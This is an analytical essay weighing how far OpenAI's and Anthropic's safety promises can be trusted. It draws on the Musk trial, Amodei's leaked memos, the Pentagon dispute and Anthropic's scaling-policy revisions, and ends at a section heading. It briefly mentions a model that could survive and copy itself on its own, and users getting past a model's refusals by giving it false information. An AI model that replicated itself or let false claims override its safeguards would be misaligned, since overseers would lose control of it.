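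Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) praised the article as meticulously sourced and noted that Altman had given the reporters many interviews. NonZero Newsletter pointed out that many of the accusations were anonymous. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the article mostly fair but thought it sometimes framed events to look suspicious. He distrusts Altman, yet concluded from the article that Altman's account of the split with Musk was more accurate than Musk's. That concession is more informative than his criticism because it goes against his usual view.

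Since the article and the trial both relied on Sutskever, and Molo also used the Amodeis' accusations, the two should not count as separate investigations that reached the same answer. The article is most useful where it adds facts about specific safety promises. Mowshowitz quotes several of them:

- In 2023, OpenAI promised Sutskever and Leike's new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got 1% to 2%. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic.
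- Altman spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee.
- OpenAI's charter contains a clause about stopping competition with another project and assisting it instead. Dario Amodei demanded that a deal with Microsoft preserve this clause, and then found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. On Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

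The first claim matters most because it concerns a public safety commitment with a number in it. If the four people are right, readers don't need to infer anything from Altman's character. The four may not have known the company's total computing power exactly, but an honest mistake is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. OpenAI disputes the team's related belief that the company was keeping better hardware for profitable work. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, is still one of the company's largest research programmes and has more computing power than most. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the 2023 promise.

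Murati's reported answer to Leike makes her a less straightforward witness than she seemed at the trial. She accused Altman of avoiding a safety procedure, but by this account she also told Leike, a safety researcher, to stop asking for what the company had promised him.

Altman replied on his blog shortly after an attack on his home and called the article "incendiary". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quotes him as "not proud of being conflict averse" and reports his saying that he handled himself badly in the dispute with the board. Conflict aversion could explain why someone tells different people what each wants to hear. It would make deliberate scheming somewhat less likely, but it wouldn't make his assurances more reliable.

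### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about time limits and never reached the allegations. The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had been honest.

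Even a verdict on the allegations might not have settled that question. The January ruling had allowed a fraud claim to go to trial, but Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the trial that Musk's case had narrowed to claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Jurors could have decided either claim without ruling on whether anyone had set out to deceive Musk.

The jurors evidently did not accept Musk's argument that his lawsuit was timely because he could not have discovered the full extent of what OpenAI was doing until 2023. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk had not replied to either. The jury's finding about dates and these drafts make it less likely that OpenAI hid the whole plan for years, but they don't establish what Brockman and Altman wanted Musk to believe in the autumn of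 2017.

Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the jury had not ruled on the merits. He also said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", but the verdict does not support that claim.

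### What the 2017 notes can show about safety

Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). His recorded words partly support this. "Like to continue" expresses a preference, and his later assurance that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit" expresses an aim. Neither is a commitment under Kirby and colleagues' distinction. But Musk had asked for a firm commitment, and he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until 2020, so he may have believed he had received one. Similarly, a company asked for a promise about its safety policy can reply so enthusiastically that people don't notice it hasn't made one.

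The published notes are about money, control and corporate structure. They contain nothing about whether OpenAI would test a model properly or hold back a dangerous one. They do contain a little evidence of sincerity, though it comes from someone who has since left the company. On the call with Musk, when he was not trying to impress the public, Sutskever suggested describing the mission as reducing "ex risk" (existential risk) by building friendly AI.

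The entries fit a company that gives way under pressure better than one that never meant its commitments. Brockman seems to have had real scruples about misleading Musk, but he also wanted a structure that could raise far more money, and he was thinking about his own wealth. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019 and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Readers who already knew this had most of the evidence that OpenAI would change its structure when it needed money, so the journal should change their views only a little.

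The journal alone seems to justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 against OpenAI keeping a promise to withhold a dangerous model, which would lower trust in that promise from 60% to 56%. The ratio is low partly because Musk's lawyers searched a lot of private writing for these lines. The shortfall in computing power, if true, should get a much higher ratio because it concerns a safety promise OpenAI made to the public.

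The notes are also old, and the pressures on the company have changed. In November 2017, Brockman thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the following year. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion, according to TechCentral.ie, and withholding a model could cost its investors far more than was at stake in the founders' 2017 arguments.

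## Dario Amodei's leaked messages to Anthropic staff, 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often writes long messages to the company's staff, and two have leaked. In July 2025, WIRED reported on one about raising money from Gulf states. In March 2026, The Information, a technology news site, published another that attacked OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote both messages for staff to read, whereas Greg Brockman wrote his journal for himself.

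Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, could find no other leaks of Amodei's messages. Whoever leaked these two presumably found them unusually interesting or embarrassing, so the messages are a poor guide to what he normally writes. But the second leak came in the same week that Anthropic refused a demand from the US government, though it stood to lose a great deal, so readers can compare his words with the company's actions.

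### The message about Gulf money

Amodei posted the first message on Slack on 20 July 2025, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). He told staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier of AI. The company therefore planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

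Amodei conceded that this would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". He described "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" as a "pretty difficult principle" for a business. But The American Bazaar reports that he wanted only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", so that Anthropic would keep control of its decisions. It also cites an earlier CNBC report that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money over national security concerns.

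The line about bad people rejects only an absolute rule. Someone who thinks a company should refuse most dictators' money could still agree that no large business can stop every bad person from benefiting. Readers can learn more from the decision to seek Gulf investment than from that line. Journalists mostly treated the message as a moral collapse. Futurism ran the headline *So Much for Ethical AI*, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal".

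Anthropic went ahead and took investment from the Gulf. Its funding announcements list Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in a $13 billion round in September 2025, and name MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as one of the leaders of a $30 billion round in February 2026.

None of this coverage identifies a safety commitment that Anthropic broke. Turning down Saudi money was a decision about one investor, and the company does not seem to have promised to refuse all such money. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* points out that Amodei had also argued that democracies should "set the terms" for powerful AI. That was an opinion about policy, but it gave people good reason to expect Anthropic to avoid Gulf governments. In Hawley's terms, people who expected this could be disappointed without having been betrayed.

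The reasoning in the message is more relevant to safety than the funding is. Amodei accepted something he disliked because refusing it would make it harder to keep up with competitors, and an executive could use the same argument against delaying a dangerous model. The message therefore fits a yielding company better than a steadfast one. It hardly suggests insincerity, because Amodei told his staff about the drawback himself. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 against a promise to withhold a dangerous model, the same as for Brockman's journal, seems reasonable because most companies that need capital would eventually produce a similar message.

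### The Pentagon dispute and the second leak

In autumn 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude, its AI model, "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

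On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. He threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, and to cut it off from the military and its affiliates. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

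The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman had just told his staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

Within hours, Amodei sent a message of about 1,600 words to more than 2,000 employees. The fullest free account is The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei dismissed most of OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater" and accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

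The Information published the memo on 4 March. Amodei apologised for its tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was an "out-of-date assessment". He did not withdraw any particular claim about OpenAI.

In *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) describes the apology as an attempt to placate the White House. An executive under that much pressure would probably have apologised whether or not he still believed what he had written, so the apology is weak evidence of whether he did.

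Albergotti also reports, from unnamed sources, that the leak encouraged officials to carry out the designation. The California court dates the formal designation to 3 March, a day before the memo appeared, which doesn't fit that account well. The leak may still have hurt the negotiations, because the department kept pursuing a contract after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

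### Checking the memo against OpenAI's contract

OpenAI published only parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). These excerpts and The Decoder's account are enough to check several of Amodei's simpler claims.

| Amodei's claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" | Correct. OpenAI published the clause. |
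| Brockman had donated a lot to Trump | Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fundraising group. |
| Palantir, a defence software company, offered AI companies a filter meant mainly to placate their staff | Unconfirmed. An unnamed person says OpenAI is not working with Palantir on its Pentagon projects. |
| Altman was making it easier for the government to punish Anthropic | Doubtful as a claim about motive. OpenAI says it told the government that it opposed the designation. |

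Amodei wrote that, late in the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this suspicious because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

OpenAI's original excerpts ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and did not mention purchased data. On 2 March, three days after Amodei wrote his memo, OpenAI announced new language against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI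 is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

These changes suggest that Amodei had found a real gap, but they also made his criticism partly out of date. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new wording a "significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Lawyers also worried that words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" would still allow the Pentagon to collect Americans' data incidentally. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had reportedly not yet signed the new terms as of 3 March.

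Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercially available data on a large scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 report showing that the government, including the Pentagon, had been collecting such data. Mulligan may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but OpenAI was reassuring the public with a false statement on the point that worried Amodei.

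The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it had its own reasons to be critical. One of its main experts, Brad Carson, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, which the site disclosed only in a later update. Neither connection affects the declassified report.

Amodei argued that Hegseth could change the policy requiring human control of weapons whenever he liked. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published clause's ban on the AI directing weapons independently applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause cites a policy by date for how the Pentagon must test such systems, but it doesn't clearly lock in the current requirement for human control. Amodei seems to have the better argument, unless OpenAI has stronger unpublished wording.

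OpenAI also answers that it provides its models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access would prevent the Pentagon from installing the model in a drone, but it is less clear that it would stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets.

Amodei used the phrase "safety theater" to describe technical safeguards, which he estimated were "maybe 20% real". He argued that a model can't detect whether a human is supervising it or where its data came from, and that users can get around its refusals by giving it false information. OpenAI says it also has engineers with security clearances monitoring the work. They might notice things the model can't detect, but nobody outside has been able to test how well this monitoring works.

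Anthropic's safeguards had a similar weakness. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were "a purely contractual limit" and that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude. OpenAI had criticised other AI companies for relying on usage policies in this way. On the public evidence, Anthropic insisted on a clearer prohibition than OpenAI accepted, but OpenAI kept more technical control.

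None of this establishes that Altman lied. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Altman's statement that the two companies shared red lines would be a lie in the first case and a serious mistake in the second. Amodei's memo can't show which explanation is right, but the full contract and the negotiators' emails could help.

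### A rival as a witness

Amodei had strong motives to attack OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers and staff and had just taken over its work for the Pentagon. He also knew much more than most critics, because he had been negotiating with the same officials over the same issues and his company builds similar models. Readers can therefore give weight to the reasons he offered and very little to his insults.

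Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amodei had a 90% chance of calling the deal "safety theater" if OpenAI's safeguards were poor, and a 60% chance if they were good. The accusation would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would lower a reader's confidence that the safeguards are good from 60% to 50%. Readers who have checked the contract should rely mostly on it and not count the accusation again. The memo also adds little to the case that Altman is dishonest in general, because Amodei had already made that accusation in the notes he kept at OpenAI.

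Amodei also called OpenAI's employees, whom he had less reason to know well, "sort of a gullible bunch". Many of them had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and an OpenAI researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, said publicly that he did not think the deal was "worth it". Some employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan reports that the memo annoyed several people who had sympathised with Anthropic until then.

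OpenAI's executives have attacked Anthropic in the same way. In April 2026, Denise Dresser wrote in a memo that Anthropic had built its story "on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). That remark should hardly affect trust in Anthropic, because a competitor would probably say it whether or not it was true, and unlike Amodei's argument about purchased data, it contains nothing specific to check.

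### Candour and persuasion

Many people assume that executives say what they really think in private. Heath wrote that the memo showed how Amodei "really feels about OpenAI", and The Information called it the "unvarnished truth", at least as Amodei saw it. Some evidence supports this. Amodei had stayed calm in public while a senior Pentagon official called him a "liar", and his messages almost never leaked, so he could reasonably have expected this one to stay private. Newspapers printed his claim that Altman had given Trump "dictator-style praise", which he surely didn't intend and which made his position harder.

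But Amodei was also addressing more than 2,000 employees who had just watched the president denounce their company, and he had good reason to convince them that they were in the right. He told them that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". He also wrote that his main concern was to stop Altman's account from persuading OpenAI's employees, so he may have been giving his staff arguments to pass on to friends there. Albergotti thought the memo was bound to leak.

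The same is probably true of the July message. People who had joined Anthropic because of its ethics were likely to object to Gulf money, and admitting the drawback is a good way to win over a sceptical audience, though that doesn't make the admission false. Altman's memo about the "sloppy" deal is a clearer case, because it was called internal but also appeared on social media.

A statement is more likely to be a settled view than rhetoric if an executive repeats it to people with different interests. Amodei objected to mass surveillance in emails to the Pentagon, in his public statement and in the memo to staff, so he almost certainly means it. He called OpenAI's employees gullible only in the memo, perhaps because he was angry. His assurance to the Pentagon in January that he had "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise may be no more reliable than that insult.

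Amodei wrote to his staff that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity". This is only mildly reassuring, because even a completely cynical chief executive would be unlikely to tell 2,000 people that the red lines were just for show. A message to two close colleagues would be much better evidence.

### What refusing the Pentagon cost

Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence than either message because Hegseth had stated the penalty in advance. The company risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million and all its business with military contractors. It later argued in court that the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

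Two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

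Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic was sincere. The courts' disagreement about the government's motive has limited bearing on that question, because Hegseth had told Anthropic he would punish it if it refused, so the company knew the risk whatever his real reasons were.

The refusal also brought Anthropic customers. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300%, and Claude was briefly the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks. The new app users probably explain little of that growth, since about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses.

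When Amodei refused on 26 February, the threatened losses were explicit, and he could not count on the support that might have led even an insincere company to refuse for the publicity. By early March, according to a Reuters report that The Decoder cites, giving in would have alienated employees and new customers. His initial refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than his persistence the following week. The losses may also turn out smaller than he feared, because by August the government was discussing working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

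The restrictions Anthropic defended were narrow. It had already agreed to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. Amodei did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence once AI becomes reliable enough.

The refusal seems to justify a likelihood ratio of about 3 in Anthropic's favour for a promise to keep restrictions like these, which would raise trust from 60% to 82%. For a promise to withhold a dangerous model, a ratio of about 1.5 seems more appropriate, because giving up a government contract did not require Anthropic to fall behind in AI research, the outcome Amodei had worried about in the July message. Combining the refusal with the July message would raise trust in that promise only from 60% to about 65%.

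## Anthropic's spoken assurances and its written promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks from its models. The new version removed the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. On the same day, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on military use. The Pentagon's ultimatum probably had nothing to do with the policy change, since staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months.

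Some critics saw this as the second assurance Anthropic had gone back on. They had earlier understood the company to be promising that it would not be the one to make the most advanced AI systems more powerful. Outsiders know of that assurance only from people who remember hearing it, while the RSP is public.

### What people remember about the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The post where he said this is no longer online.

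Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a more detailed account of a conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but "only release access to second-best models", and would catch up if another company released something better.

Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong, remembers a blunter version. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as hearing in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", from employees defending their decision to work for a company in the AI race. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also thought Anthropic had made such a promise and broken it, but many employees disputed this. Habryka concedes that the evidence is "largely private".

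These people may be describing different promises. Under Gwern's version, Anthropic could train the world's most capable model but not release it. Bloom's version might also rule out training it, depending on whether an unreleased model "pushes the frontier".

Anthropic published much less on the subject. In a 2023 essay about its approach to safety, it said it held back some research to avoid speeding up AI progress, but this was not a promise about future models. Some employees have since said that staying behind the frontier was one of the company's priorities at the time but never an explicit commitment.

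### Misheard, loosely put or deliberately vague

It is unlikely that everyone misheard. But their accounts are not fully independent, because Gwern wrote after Moskovitz spoke up, and Bloom and Habryka are colleagues. Later accusations that rely on the same recollections, such as those in Mikhail Samin's dossier on Anthropic, should not count as further evidence.

Better support comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who wrote in 2026 that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" had probably done more than the RSP to attract recruits who worried about safety. Thomas had no obvious reason to invent something that reflects badly on his employer, so people at Anthropic evidently did talk this way. His remark doesn't establish exactly what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern.

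Amodei may have been describing the company's strategy at the time, which his listeners took for a lasting promise. The early releases fit this explanation. Gwern points out that the first two versions of Claude were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, except in how much text Claude 2 could handle at once. By spring 2026, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's products "very clearly the frontier". A company that sincerely meant to stay behind, and changed its mind when competition grew, would have released products in the same pattern.

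Amodei may instead have been vague on purpose. Moskovitz had money to invest and Gwern had many readers, so Amodei had reason to reassure them both. But listeners would remember a deliberately vague assurance in much the same way as a carelessly worded one. Notes or emails from 2022 might show which it was, but nobody has published any.

Anthropic's defenders suspect that safety-minded people turned vague remarks into a promise because they wanted to believe it. This may be partly true, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic let the belief spread. Mowshowitz, who had the same impression, argues that the company must have known people were making career decisions based on it, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected them.

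The episode is a good reason to give almost no weight to Anthropic's unwritten assurances about its plans. It is much weaker evidence about the company's written promises. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 against a written promise to withhold a dangerous model seems reasonable, and would lower trust in that promise from 60% to 56%.

### The promise to pause

The written promise was much clearer. The first RSP, which took effect in September 2023, grouped Anthropic's safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require stricter protection against misuse and theft. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

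Anthropic used the words "we commit to" when it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

The promise had exceptions from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies and trace how the main exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. The second version allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk, but it would have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government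 to regulate.

Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle. Mowshowitz replies that the clause read like a provision for emergencies, not a statement that Anthropic would hold back only if everybody else did. Both are fair readings. Other people can check the text they are arguing about, but they can't check Amodei's conversation with Gwern.

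Readers can also check press reports against the text. TIME, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 never to train a system unless it could "guarantee in advance" that its safety measures were adequate. The original commitment was to follow the safety procedures for each level, which is demanding but falls short of a guarantee.

### Three earlier revisions

Anthropic changed the policy three times before the 2026 rewrite. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes, and the company also keeps a web page of shorter notices.

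| Version | Examples of what Anthropic loosened | How it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. A model's ability to survive and copy itself on its own would prompt more tests, not automatically stricter safeguards. | Changelog, with a separate admission of past lapses |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. | Changelog, but not the notice on the web page |
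| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. | Changelog and web page |

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted to several small breaches of the first version, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these breaches had not made its models significantly less safe. Few outsiders could have discovered them, so the admission is some evidence of honesty. The new version was more lenient on some of the same points, although Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

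The March 2025 change was harder to notice. The web notice describes "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds from time to time, but not the commitment it replaced. The changelog includes both, along with Anthropic's explanation that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Disclosing the change there was better than hiding it, but few people read changelogs.

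Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It argued that very few employees could steal a model, and that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That may be correct, but a company that found the standard too difficult to meet might have made the same change at the same time, so the timing is a reason to examine the argument closely.

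### What version 3.0 removed and added

The 2026 version was a complete rewrite. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to put in place. As an example of the third, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

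Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it will maintain whatever other companies do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build anything similar. It also promises a delay if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, and Anthropic can't match them. Neither condition would apply in a close race against a careless competitor.

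Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some unreleased ones. It would also publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, which it said were not hard commitments. An outside reviewer would have to assess a Risk Report if it covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version.

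Anthropic announced the main changes openly, but outsiders had to find some of the others. Williams and Freund noticed that it had removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, without explaining why. It had also dropped a promise to produce a full safety argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. A few weeks later, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised them in version 3.1. One revision clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

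### Kaplan's explanation

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an on-record interview with TIME. He said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This closely resembles Amodei's argument for Gulf investment in his leaked message of July 2025. But Kaplan was speaking to a reporter and must have expected unflattering headlines. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". He could have protected the company's reputation by talking only about better science, so his admission that competition mattered is believable.

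Kaplan also said, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." This statement deserves much less weight, because any company would want people to think this, and the change in the policy contradicts it. Anthropic used to promise to stop in certain circumstances, and the new policy would let it continue in many of them.

### The defence and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky argues that companies know too little about future AI to choose binding rules wisely, and that Anthropic had sometimes chosen badly. Williams and Freund report his further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean an expensive pause, staff would be tempted to conclude that it hadn't.

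He acknowledges that moving away from an implied promise to pause is the biggest change in the new version. He also thinks a company acting alone could do more harm than good while there is little political will to slow AI down.

His critics accept much of this. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause when pausing makes no sense, merely because it once said it would. They object that Anthropic benefited from a promise it should not have made, and that other people had relied on that promise.

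Habryka says that employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them like Odysseus to the mast. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. This is hearsay from a committed critic, but he also points to a written exchange. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted the pause commitment and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

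Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. The complaint he was answering supports him up to a point, because it was partly about whether the conditions were clear. But he also dismissed doubts about the policy by repeating the word "commitment", so a reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would stop when it reached one of those lines.

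Thomas thinks the Hubinger quotation is a poor example, but he largely confirms Habryka's account. He writes that many employees in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and says he was also at fault. He adds that Karnofsky was consistent from the beginning, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky described a weaker kind of commitment than his colleagues did. Karnofsky therefore doesn't seem to have invented his defence after the fact, but his consistency does little for people who relied on what others at the company said.

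Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit safety-minded staff and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. On regulation, he replied that it was meant to show that such rules could work, so that governments would later turn them into law.

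If Anthropic's policy was a commitment in Kirby and colleagues' sense, competition was not a sufficient excuse for dropping it. If it was only a plan, staff should not have told people it was binding. Either way, Anthropic changed the promise before it faced the situation it was worried about, in which it would have had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise.

### Announcing a reversal

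An openly announced reversal should lower trust in a company less than a quiet one, but the openness mainly affects trust in the company's honesty. The table assumes that a reader starts with the same priors as in the earlier example of steadfast, yielding and insincere companies, and it uses invented chances for each kind of reversal.

| | Steadfast | Yielding | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reversal | 60% | 30% | 10% |
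| Chance of an open reversal | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| After an open reversal | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a quiet reversal | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| After a quiet reversal | 17% | 42% | 42% |

After an open reversal, the reader is no more suspicious of the company's sincerity, but is half as confident that it will make a serious sacrifice to keep its word. A quiet reversal also makes the reader think insincerity is about four times as likely.

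Anthropic's reversal was much closer to the open kind. The company published its reasons, let an executive answer questions and acted before the promise became inconvenient in practice. However, Thomas says a broad group of staff could read early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Companies normally discuss policies before changing them, and the board approved this one only shortly before publication. But for much of that year, someone deciding whether to join or support Anthropic could have relied on a promise that its staff were already thinking of replacing.

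There is also a case for rewarding openness, because companies would have less reason to be honest about a reversal if critics punished it as severely as a hidden one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have kept the pause promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They began with a rather negative view of the new policy but came to prefer it.

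Mowshowitz answers that the old policy relied on public anger to enforce it. If a company can drop a promise without much criticism by giving a thoughtful explanation, the promise will not restrain it for long. It seems possible to accept both arguments by giving Anthropic credit for its candour while expecting less of its future promises.

A likelihood ratio of about 3 against Anthropic seems appropriate for a promise to withhold a dangerous model, which would lower trust from 60% to 33%. That is a larger change than any of the leaked messages justifies, because Anthropic withdrew a promise of exactly this kind. Readers who already took the escape clause seriously should lower their trust less. Readers who counted Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon in its favour, at a ratio of 1.5, would end up at about 43%. They should not also count the July message against it, because that message and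 the new policy rest on the same reasoning about competitors.

### METR's check on the August risk report

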